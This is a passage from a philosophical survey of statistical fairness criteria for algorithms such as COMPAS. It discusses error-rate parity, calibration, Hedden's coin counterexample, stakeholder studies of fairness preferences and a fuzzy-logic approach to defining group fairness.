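| Released, among those who would reoffend (false negative rate) | 9% | 23% |
| Would reoffend, among those detained (precision) | 70% | 80% |

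Two people with the same risk always get the same decision, yet the false positive rate is almost four times as high in C as in D because C has many people just above the threshold, 40% of whom would not have reoffended. The court could bring C's rate down to D's by releasing 33 of the 40 people in C with a 60% risk, but it would still detain all ten people in D with that risk, who would have good reason to object. Precision also differs between the groups, so the objection applies equally to Northpointe's test for the "higher risk" label.

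In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the right threshold for everyone is a 25% risk, which means detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be a threshold of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, but the discussion that follows makes the intended order clear.) Courts would unnecessarily jail white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. If those released committed violent crimes, the victims would often be people in their own communities.

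In the Broward data, the predictions were no worse for Black defendants than for white defendants. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel were able to close the gap in false positive rates by discarding information. They gave high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same score, and the two rates became equal once the 76% had fallen to 57%, not much better than a coin toss. Some researchers had hoped that requiring equal error rates would instead push developers to collect better data about the group with more errors.

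A group's false positive rate can also fall when its members are treated worse. Suppose police start arresting people in C for minor drug offences and nothing else changes for the group. The arrests add 50 defendants with a 10% risk of reoffending, all of whom the court releases. C's false positive rate drops from 33% to 18%, because the calculation now includes 45 more non-reoffenders, none of whom is detained.

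Foulds and Pan answer that the infra-marginality objection assumes that risk is a good measure of what people deserve and that groups differ in risk for legitimate reasons. If police had unfairly jailed many people in C, raising their risk to 60%, applying a single threshold would punish them a second time. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending reflect past discrimination, but deny that this makes the risk estimates inaccurate or that altering them would lead to better policy.

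Both points seem right to me, since a court can apply one standard to present risks and still take part in an injustice. But the false positive rate is poor evidence of that injustice, because C's rate would be just as high even if injustice had not caused the difference in risk. The philosopher Fabian Beigang has proposed comparing groups only after matching their members on relevant features. If an auditor reweighted D to have the same mix of risks as C, every rate in the table would match. The dispute would then be about which features are relevant.

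### Coins and rooms

The groups in the court example have different base rates, but Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fair algorithm can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. Each person in Hedden's example randomly receives a coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly goes to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

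The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is fair. It ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant feature, and no other algorithm can be expected to predict as well.
3. With some assignments of coins and people to rooms, the coin algorithm violates the criterion.
4. The criterion is therefore not necessary for fairness.

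"Fair" here means not unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to.

For premise 3, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance, so one expects 9 + 1 = 10 heads. Room B has 10 coins at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4, so one expects 6 + 4 = 10. In room A the algorithm predicts heads for 12 people, 3 of whom get tails. Since 10 people in the room get tails, the false positive rate is 3/10. In room B it predicts heads for 10 people, 4 of whom get tails, so the rate is 4/10. The other criteria fail too:

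| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
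| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

These are ten of the 11 criteria that Hedden examines. The eleventh is calibration within groups, which the algorithm can't violate. A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room, because the label already contains everything relevant and the room adds nothing. Precision fails because the coins above 0.5 are better bets in room A than in room B. (All the criteria concern expected results, so a lucky run of tosses doesn't count as a violation.)

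Hedden answers the objection that predictions about coins are too trivial to be unfair. He replies that this concedes premise 2, and that one could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making them unfair to either room. Race is nothing like a randomly assigned room, and real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, but a single counterexample, however unusual, is enough to refute a claim about all fair algorithms.

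### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the counterexample but deny that we can learn much from it about systems like COMPAS. We can find a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly, so it relies on what similar people did.

They think this difference matters morally. A car insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record or from the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. Many people would object to the second method, since the driver isn't responsible for how others drive. It conflicts with the principle, which several philosophers defend, that one should treat people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this principle, as when a doctor in an emergency uses statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life. But if predictions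 based on other people need a justification, part of it might be that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which equal error rates might ensure.

Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion would do this. They argue that a criterion can be necessary for fair predictions based on other people's data, as nearly all machine learning predictions are, even if it isn't necessary for fair predictions in general.

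The logic is sound, but Hedden has a second version of the example that is harder to answer this way. In it, a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults from ordinary data, and the applicants are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up in each. The applicants could complain that the bank judged them by other people's behaviour, but those in one room would have no more reason to complain than those in the other. Anyone who thinks error rates must be equal between races, but not between rooms, needs a reason that concerns race, such as a history of oppression, and the distinction between one's own data and other people's doesn't provide one.

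### Calibration

The coin example satisfies calibration, but that doesn't prove calibration is necessary, so Hedden argues for it separately. If a score of 0.7 went with an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and a 60% chance in another, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on the person's group. Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, also rejects equal false positive rates and favors calibration. Applying one threshold to miscalibrated scores amounts to applying different thresholds to people's actual risks. On Long's view, someone whom a calibrated system wrongly labels dangerous can complain of the mistake, but can't cite their group's false positive rate as proof that belonging to the group raised their risk of being mislabeled.

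COMPAS is a real example of miscalibration between women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that in Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 or above would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk assessment tools for women and men.

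Calibration may require a system to take group membership into account. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. Calibration would then conflict with a requirement to ignore group membership, and Hedden would be inclined to give up that requirement.

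Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness. Suppose 100 people apply for loans from a poor neighbourhood, 40 with a 90% chance of repaying and 60 with a 20% chance. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood gives them all a score of 0.48, which is calibrated. If its cut-off is 0.5, it refuses everyone, including the 40 excellent borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, and note that a bank could use such scores to exclude minority applicants while passing a calibration test.

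Other writers doubt that fairness requires calibration at all. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The claim about hiring is open to question, though, because Cleary's definition of test bias, which is close to calibration, came out of a debate about tests for jobs and college places. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, understand unfairness as wrongful discrimination and conclude that miscalibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. If they are right, showing that fairness requires calibration or equal error rates in one case doesn't show that it does in other cases.

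*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) discusses in detail a counterexample to calibration by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. In the example, an algorithm uses only credit ratings to score the accident risk of drivers in four groups of equal size.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
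| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

At a score of 5%, old drivers are safer than young ones, and at a score of 10% they are more dangerous, so the scores are not calibrated by age. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average actual risk of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither group and proposes replacing calibration with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates.

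Hu doesn't share the intuition that this algorithm is fair. Among young drivers, credit ratings don't predict accident risk, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit. An old driver with good credit gets too high a score compared with a young driver, and isn't helped by the fact that old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low. Base rate tracking has a similar but more general weakness, because a score could satisfy it while ranking the people within each group backwards.

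Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way. Their criterion, Spanning, follows from calibration and keeps some of its properties, but unlike calibration it can be satisfied together with separation in nontrivial cases. By the impossibility theorems, however, an imperfect score that satisfies separation when base rates differ can't also satisfy sufficiency, so at least one score value will still correspond to different chances of the outcome in different groups, which was the main complaint against miscalibrated scores.

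### What a score means for one person

Hu objects to the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others. In Hu's example, everyone in the next table has a score of 8, and the eight groups are the same size. The figures are the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

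| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white woman aged 20, an 8 therefore means 80% if one considers only her race, 67.5% if one considers only her sex, and 70% if one considers her race, sex and age together.

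Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To turn a group statistic into a probability for one person, one has to decide which of the person's groups is the right one, and anyone who relies on calibration by race is assuming that it is race. Adding more groups helps but doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, one can form a group from the people it gets wrong. If someone did know the right group for each person, they could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

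This also explains why calibration looks so strong in the coin example. Hedden solves the reference class problem by stipulating that each label gives the coin's true chance of heads, but a defendant's or borrower's score isn't guaranteed to give that person's true chance of the predicted outcome.

A defender of calibration can make the weaker claim that if a score is calibrated by race, someone who knows only the score would learn nothing more, on average, from also knowing the person's race. That is useful in a court with a history of racial bias, even if it leaves open what the score means for Emily. Hu thinks an assurance about averages is little comfort to the person being judged, but allows that calibration might have some other justification, such as helping to find problems. The objection also applies to other group statistics, including base rate tracking, whenever someone uses them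 to say how a particular person should be treated.

### Gaps as evidence

A criterion that isn't necessary for fairness may still help detect unfairness. Hedden allows that violating any of the ten rejected criteria might be some evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or on a stand-in for it. This evidence is weaker the more often fair systems violate the same criterion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of courts use a harsher threshold for one group, and that 90% of these courts have a large gap in false positive rates. If the groups' distributions of risk differ a lot, perhaps 60% of the other courts have a large gap too. Finding a large gap at a court then raises the probability that it uses a harsher threshold only from 20% to 27%. But if the groups have similar distributions of risk, and only 10% of the other courts have a large gap, the probability rises to 69%.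 A gap in error rates is much stronger evidence of a harsher threshold when the groups have similar distributions of risk.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman proposes a different warning sign, which is that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups. Such a difference may mean that the institution weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. Hellman treats it as possible evidence of unfairness and does not claim that fairness requires equal ratios. Her caution is justified, because the ratio is 3.8 in group C and 0.4 in group D although the court weighs mistakes identically in both. An auditor who finds such a difference should then check the margin directly, by asking whether the least risky people the court detains are equally risky in both groups.

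Even if the threshold is the same, a gap may mean that a system predicts less well for one group. In room B, nobody is at fault, because the coins really are closer to even. But a lender's predictions might be vague because it never collected the records that would distinguish good borrowers from bad ones in a minority group. The lender could have done better, and those borrowers have a fair complaint that an equal threshold doesn't resolve.

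Hedden goes further and argues that violating the criteria isn't even a small unfairness that other merits outweigh, because the coin algorithm is perfectly fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly read the impossibility theorems as conflicts between flawed criteria rather than as limits on fairness. This reasoning is convincing against the claim that unequal rates are unfair between any two groups. But unequal rates could still be unfair between particular groups, because of those groups' history or what the decisions do to them.

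### Predictions and decisions

Part of the disagreement may come from using one property to judge both predictions and decisions. Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions, and the same prediction can have very different uses. For example, a court could use a score for the risk of missing a hearing to decide whom to jail or whom to send a reminder. Both uses need a score that is reliable for every group. But a false positive puts a defendant in jail for weeks in the first use and causes only a moment's annoyance in the second, so unequal false positive rates matter far more when the court uses the score to jail people.

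Hellman connects calibration with what to believe, given the evidence. Deciding what to do is a further question that depends on the benefits and harms of each decision. This distinction fits Foulds and Pan's advice to consider equal selection rates when a decision distributes something valuable, and equal error rates when the harm comes from mistakes. It also fits Reich and Vijaykumar's proposal to combine a calibrated score with equal error rates in the decisions based on it.

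Hedden compares the choice to one facing a city that wants to charge drivers for entering at rush hour but worries about the poor. The city could exempt low earners, which would weaken the scheme, or it could charge everyone and cut low earners' income tax. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk score unchanged and address injustice by other means, such as criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups.

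Those other means are not always available. A company that sells risk scores to police departments doesn't control how they use them, and neither the company nor a local authority can pass national reforms. Hedden accepts that in such cases there may be good reason to change a fair algorithm, or stop using it, because of its consequences.

The line between prediction and decision can also be hard to draw. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think that assuming a Black man is a member of staff can itself wrong him, even if the assumption has no further consequences. COMPAS raises a more practical difficulty, because its scores are predictions but the "higher risk" label behind ProPublica's error rates also depends on a choice of cut-off. Whether that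 label is a prediction or already part of a decision affects which property it should have.

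## Asking the people concerned which property should be equal

Institutions have to choose which property should be equal across groups even though philosophers don't agree on one. According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), data scientists usually choose the metric and the groups to compare without involving the people affected. Several research teams have tried asking people other than data scientists.

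Studies differ in what they ask participants to do. Some researchers explain a list of criteria and ask people to rank them or to accept or reject each one. Others ask people to judge particular predictions or systems, then infer which criterion best fits those judgments. A few let people write their own criteria. The first two methods limit people to the researchers' list, and with the second, people may not recognize the criterion attributed to them. Writing criteria gives people more freedom, but the results are harder to compare, and most people need help turning an idea into a formula.

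The studies also differ in whom they count as a stakeholder. The term can mean people the system makes decisions about, people who use it at work, or any member of the public who might one day be affected. In the studies below, no participant's own loan, bail or family case depended on the answers.

### Inferring a criterion from judgments

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied which criterion best matched the views of ordinary people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 100 workers judged predictions of reoffending and 100 judged predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and actual outcome, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Workers had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory, and why.

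There were four candidate criteria: independence (under the name demographic parity), equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is one minus precision. The researchers assumed that someone who held a given criterion would tend to pick the algorithm that was more unequal by that criterion, though not every time. Each candidate started with a probability of 25%, which they updated after every answer by Bayes' rule. Suppose, for example, that an answer has a 70% chance if the worker cares about independence and a 50% chance under each of the other criteria. The probability of independence then rises to

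0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.5) = 32%

A program chose each new question to separate the remaining candidates as well as possible, so 20 questions were usually enough. Simulations with random questions took at least 600.

Independence clearly matched (with a probability above 80%) 80% of the workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion clearly matched more than 4%, and the remaining workers did not clearly match any of the four. In their preregistered hypotheses, the researchers had instead expected most people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

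Independence is also the easiest of the four criteria to check, because it ignores actual outcomes. To see whether this explained the result, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller test that showed participants the disparities under all four criteria. Independence still matched the responses of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. They describe both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is less than half, so the cancer finding looks much less secure.

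The experiment also couldn't detect support for any option beyond its four candidates, and the word "discriminatory" may have drawn attention to differences between groups. In a separate survey, the researchers let accuracy vary. One system was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, while another was right for 86% of both, so the equal system was less accurate for both groups. People gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were higher, as they were for skin cancer than for flu.

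### Choosing from a list

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, heard a different answer from people closer to the decisions. Since 2016, staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The researchers built a similar tool with synthetic data and interviewed eight social workers or social-work students and four parents about it. For ethical reasons, they did not interview children or parents involved with the county's child welfare system.

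The interviewers asked three questions about each of five attributes: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's sex. Should the tool ignore the attribute? Should it rate the same share of each group as high-risk, as independence requires? Should it be equally accurate at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases in each group, as separation requires? Separation got 67% support, independence 43% and ignoring the attribute 42%.

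Support for independence depended on the attribute. Seven of the 12 wanted it for the child's sex and six for race, but only three for age, since several thought younger children were at higher risk. One reason was that a small child may not be able to tell anyone about the abuse. People concerned about discrimination disagreed about whether the tool should have access to a family's race. One feared that access would allow systemic racism, while another thought the tool needed this information to counteract racial bias.

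The percentages are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. One answered "no" to independence because they thought similar rates would be good but weren't necessary for a tool to be fair. Another answered "no" because they thought forcing the rates to match would be "manipulating the situation". Others answered as if they had been asked whether equal rates would be enough to make the tool fair. Someone who answered "no" might therefore still have welcomed equal rates.

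The support for separation may also be weaker than it appears. The interviewers described separation as equal accuracy, and many participants mostly wanted the tool to be as accurate as possible for everyone. They generally opposed making it less accurate for one group to match another, a practice Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize as levelling down.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 12 participants which case, if either, should have priority in each of 14 pairs. All 12 agreed on only one pair, where they put the more serious allegation first. Some participants called a single prediction unfair just because they thought it was wrong. Ben-David and colleagues would call such a prediction mistaken rather than unfair, but not everyone uses "unfair" that way.

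Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, had people negotiate as well as choose. (EARN stands for "explain, ask, review, negotiate".) The 18 participants, who had no background in AI, examined a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad with 76% accuracy, using a German dataset of 1,000 people. They counted as stakeholders because a bank might use such a model on them. An interactive program explained six group criteria and two individual ones. The individual criteria were counterfactual fairness, which compares an applicant's rating with the one they would get if they belonged to a different group, and consistency, which compares it with the ratings of the five most similar applicants.

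Seven participants ranked conditional demographic parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Those who preferred conditional demographic parity liked comparing people with similar jobs, savings or credit histories, which they thought were better indicators of a person's ability to repay. Nobody ranked plain independence first. Srivastava and colleagues had not offered conditional demographic parity or any criterion of individual fairness, so some of the people they matched with independence might have preferred one of these.

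The researchers then formed three teams with mixed preferences and asked each for a unanimous decision.

- **Team 1** narrowed the list by majority vote until it was split three to three. It agreed to apply conditional demographic parity first and to check counterfactual fairness if someone complained.
- **Team 2** heard everyone's reasons, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually chose conditional demographic parity, backed up by both individual criteria.
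- **Team 3** held a debate dominated by two people. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional demographic parity second.

All three teams reached agreement by combining criteria, which may have postponed some of the conflict. Ranking one criterion above another doesn't settle how much of the first a bank should give up for a large improvement in the second.

### Writing new criteria

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people apply any criterion to any of the 20 features in the same German data, set a tolerance for each, and describe their own criteria. The 26 people whose answers they analysed produced 128 pairings of a feature with a criterion. Counterfactual fairness appeared 31 times, custom criteria 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times, and again nobody chose independence. Most participants used different criteria for different features, and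 ten changed their order of priority during the session.

Sex and foreign-worker status were the most popular features, with 21 people choosing each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people chose whether the applicant had a telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependents. An auditor could compare approval rates for people with and without telephones, but most of these participants don't seem to have thought of people without telephones as a disadvantaged group. They thought having a telephone had little to do with repaying a loan.

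This helps explain the appeal of counterfactual fairness, the most popular criterion in the study. It required that an applicant's rating stay the same when only one feature in the file was changed. A model that ignores sex always passes this test for sex, even if it relies on other features that reveal it. The criterion is therefore close to a rule against using irrelevant information, and it can miss the indirect discrimination that comparisons between groups are good at finding.

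The researchers recruited 30 people but excluded four who judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about ability to pay. They also left out some answers from three others, who wanted certain features removed from the model. These exclusions were reasonable in a study of outcomes, but they mean the results understate how many people judge fairness by something other than outcomes.

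In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to say in their own words what fairness meant in credit rating. The participants then saw cards explaining eight existing criteria, and turned their own ideas into testable rules with help from software and a researcher. Each participant wrote between one and five criteria, for a total of 47.

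| Type of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 | Among applicants with good credit, unskilled workers are as likely as others to get a good rating |
| Combination of existing outcome metrics | 8 | 6 | Women and men get good ratings equally often, and changing an applicant's sex never changes the rating |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Among applicants with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers are as likely as others to get a good rating |
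| Rule about procedure | 18 | 12 | The model must not use sex, foreign-worker status or telephone |

The example of a new metric fits Kawamoto's scheme easily. It requires

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, short loan, foreign worker) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, short loan, not a foreign worker)

which is equal false positive rates with one more condition. But three of the six new metrics didn't compare groups at all. They concerned the model's overall false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom it rates as bad. Together with the 18 rules about procedure, at least 21 of the 47 criteria were therefore not parity criteria. And of the 15 that used existing metrics, only two concerned a legally protected characteristic.

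Ten of the procedural rules excluded features from the model. The other eight specified how much features should count. One participant wanted credit history to have the most weight, savings to have some, and sex and age to have none. This rule is easy to check in a simple model that gives each feature a weight, if the features are on a common scale, but it is harder to check in a complex model.

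The participants' interest in procedure seems to have been largely their own. They asked to exclude some features altogether, which the software could not do, so the researchers had to program those rules by hand during the sessions. The set-up may still have encouraged some of this interest, because the software included tools for writing rules about features and the researchers had explained which features the law protects.

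All eight combinations required every part to hold, which can be hard to achieve. A bank that ignores sex passes the second part of the combination in the table, but it fails the first part if men and women differ enough in the features it does use. To pass both, it would have to change how it weighs those features, which might reduce accuracy considerably.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues found that participants also wanted small tolerances, averaging about 3% to 6% for several of the most common pairings. These are far stricter than the four-fifths rule. The study's test data contained only 200 applicants. If a bank tossed a coin to decide on each of 100 applicants from each of two groups, the groups' approval rates would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 44% of the time. People can reasonably want very small gaps, but an auditor would need much more data to tell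 whether a bank had achieved them.

### How information changes the answer

The studies so far suggest that the options on offer affect what people choose. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, kept the options much the same and varied the background information. They described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one version, a model trained only on A is right 88% of the time and a model trained only on B 78% of the time. Participants rated three possible systems for the whole hospital on a scale from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

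| System | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference preserved | 88% | 78% |

The survey had 28 questions, which varied the accuracy of the group-specific models and the amount of training data for each group. When the group-specific models were equally accurate, the 85 participants rated both equal systems fairer than the unequal one. When they had no information about group-specific accuracy, they preferred the equal system at the higher level. But when they saw a ten-point difference between the groups, the system that preserved this difference got the highest average rating.

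This last preference is puzzling, because the first system in the table is just as good for A and better for B. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the group-specific figures as an anchor and judged each system by how far it departed from them. They also connect the result with infra-marginality, since participants may have thought that the groups differed for legitimate reasons. Another possibility is that some participants didn't believe a shared system could do so much better for B. The statistical evidence that participants preferred the unequal system is strong when the alternative is equality at the average, which makes A worse off, but weaker when the alternative is equality at the higher level.

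Participants' ratings also depended on the apparent cause of the gap. When the group with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that group had less data, participants usually rated the unequal system significantly higher than the alternatives. They seem to have been more willing to accept a gap when cancer was harder to detect in one group than when the developers had collected too little data from that group.

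This result may not reflect public opinion. The researchers recruited through their university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories, and data science groups on LinkedIn. Fifty-two of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7, so the group was more like the people who build such systems than the patients who depend on them. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish and another 109 failed checks for speed, attention or consistency.

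The questions also concerned accuracy, which differs from the error rates that separation compares. Suppose each group has 100 patients, 10 of whom have cancer. If a detector misses all 10 cancers in one group but raises no false alarms, and misses one cancer and raises 9 false alarms in the other, it is 90% accurate for both. Participants who approved of equal accuracy might well object to that system.

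### Who disagrees, and about what

Political views can affect the answers as well. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 people in the United States whether it was fair to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions, including previous offences, age and race. People on the left generally rated the use of these facts as less fair than people on the right did, although both groups ranked the facts in a similar order. A panel with a different political balance might therefore rule out more or fewer facts, even if its members agreed about which were least fair to use. People with closely related personal experience also answered differently from those without it.

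Other studies have found smaller differences. In the crime scenario of Srivastava and colleagues, independence matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. Much of the disagreement is also within groups. The participants in the EARN study were all potential borrowers without AI training, and they still could not agree on a criterion.

Self-interest is also a problem. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged an algorithm to be less fair when it decided against them. For this reason, the researchers in both 2026 credit studies did not tell participants how the model would rate them. This probably made the answers more impartial, but it removed the personal stake that was the reason for asking those affected.

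### What agreement can justify

Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, meaning that it records what people think. But they also argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness in a setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. This conclusion needs a further premise, because people can agree on something unjust. If group A makes up 90% of a bank's customers, a majority vote could adopt whichever criterion suits A, and group B would lose the protection that group fairness is meant to provide. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that neither the most popular choice nor a negotiated consensus removes biases that are widespread in society.

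One reply is that asking people can make a choice legitimate even if it doesn't make the choice correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that a technology needs acceptance from the community, sometimes called a "social license", to do much good. The impossibility theorems strengthen this reply because someone has to choose between criteria that reasonable people defend, and a data scientist has no special authority to make that choice for others. Tong and colleagues add that people may lose trust in a system if its designers remove differences that the public considers justified.

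This is a good argument for public involvement, but these studies are too small and artificial to provide much legitimacy. Twelve interviewees cannot consent on behalf of a county, and no bank or agency had to follow what the participants decided. Views about loans also may not carry over to other decisions. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* points out that researchers had tested several earlier assessment tools on loans or child welfare but not on recruitment, where people may want something different. The question may also be too narrow, because people who would rather not have an algorithm screen families at all cannot express this by choosing between independence and separation.

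The objection that ordinary people can't understand the criteria is less convincing. In *I think this is fair*, nine of the 26 participants said that understanding the terms took considerable time and effort, but the 18 people who wrote their own criteria later scored an average of 89 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. Most people can apparently learn enough to take part if a researcher spends an hour or two with them, though offering this to all of a bank's customers would be expensive.

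The other main reply is that the people affected know things that designers don't. Cheng and colleagues describe a plan to change school start times in Boston, meant to cut busing costs, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of students of different ages. Its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools. The new times would have been especially hard on poorer parents, who often can't change their working hours, and the city never adopted the plan.

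A parent could have explained this without having any view about parity criteria. Similarly, one participant in the child-welfare interviews noted that public assistance can protect a family or be a sign that it is struggling, depending on why the family needs it. Such knowledge bears directly on what a decision does to people and who should count as having an equal claim, which are questions Baumann and colleagues ask before choosing a criterion. It supports asking people about their circumstances more than it supports asking them to choose a formula. For the child-welfare tool, the parents likely to know most are those the county has already investigated, but the researchers felt unable to interview them.

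## Combining axioms with stakeholders' judgments

Most people find it easier to say how discriminatory a particular gap seems than to write a formula for fairness, so Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, propose dividing the work between experts and stakeholders. Experts first define fairness in a logic that allows statements to be partly true, leaving open exactly what counts as "discrimination" and similar terms. Stakeholders in each setting then judge the degree to which those terms apply, for example that an 18-point gap in loan approvals counts as discrimination to degree 0.4. A bank and a hospital could therefore share a definition of fairness but judge discrimination differently.

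The axioms here are rules for combining statements, whereas "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get" are claims about people or data.

Instead of a 20% tolerance borrowed from the four-fifths rule, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want tolerances that people can interpret and discuss.

### Degrees of truth

In ordinary logic a statement is either true (1) or false (0). Fuzzy logic also allows every value in between. If an applicant is 32, "this applicant is young" might be true to degree 0.7. The 0.7 need not be a probability, since the lender may know the applicant's exact age and still find "young" vague.

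Once statements can be partly true, "and" needs a new rule, called a t-norm, which gives the truth value of "X and Y" from the values x and y. The rule for "implies", called the residuum, follows from it. "X implies Y" has the largest value z for which "x and z" is no greater than y. If x is no greater than y, the implication is completely true. Otherwise its value depends on which of three standard logics one uses:

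| Logic | x and y | x implies y, if x > y | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.2 implies 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | x × y | y / x | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Gödel | The smaller of x and y | y | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if this is negative | 1 − x + y | 0 | 0.9 |

"Not X" means that X implies something completely false. If X has truth value x, "not X" has value 1 − x in Łukasiewicz logic. In Product and Gödel logic, its value is 1 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise.

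The three logics differ most when many doubtful statements are combined. If ten statements are each true to degree 0.9, their combination is true to degree 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.35 in Product logic and 0.9 in Gödel logic. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest choosing the logic by asking stakeholders, in plain words, whether a combination of enough doubtful statements should eventually be false (Łukasiewicz), always keep some truth (Product), or be as true as its weakest part (Gödel).

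### The standard definition

The definition uses two basic statements. S says that one is encountering a member of the group, and E says that there is discrimination. Their truth values are s and e. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos define bias as encountering a member of the group when membership leads to discrimination, and fairness as the absence of bias. In the strictest version,

bias = s ⋆ e

fairness = (bias ⇒ 0)

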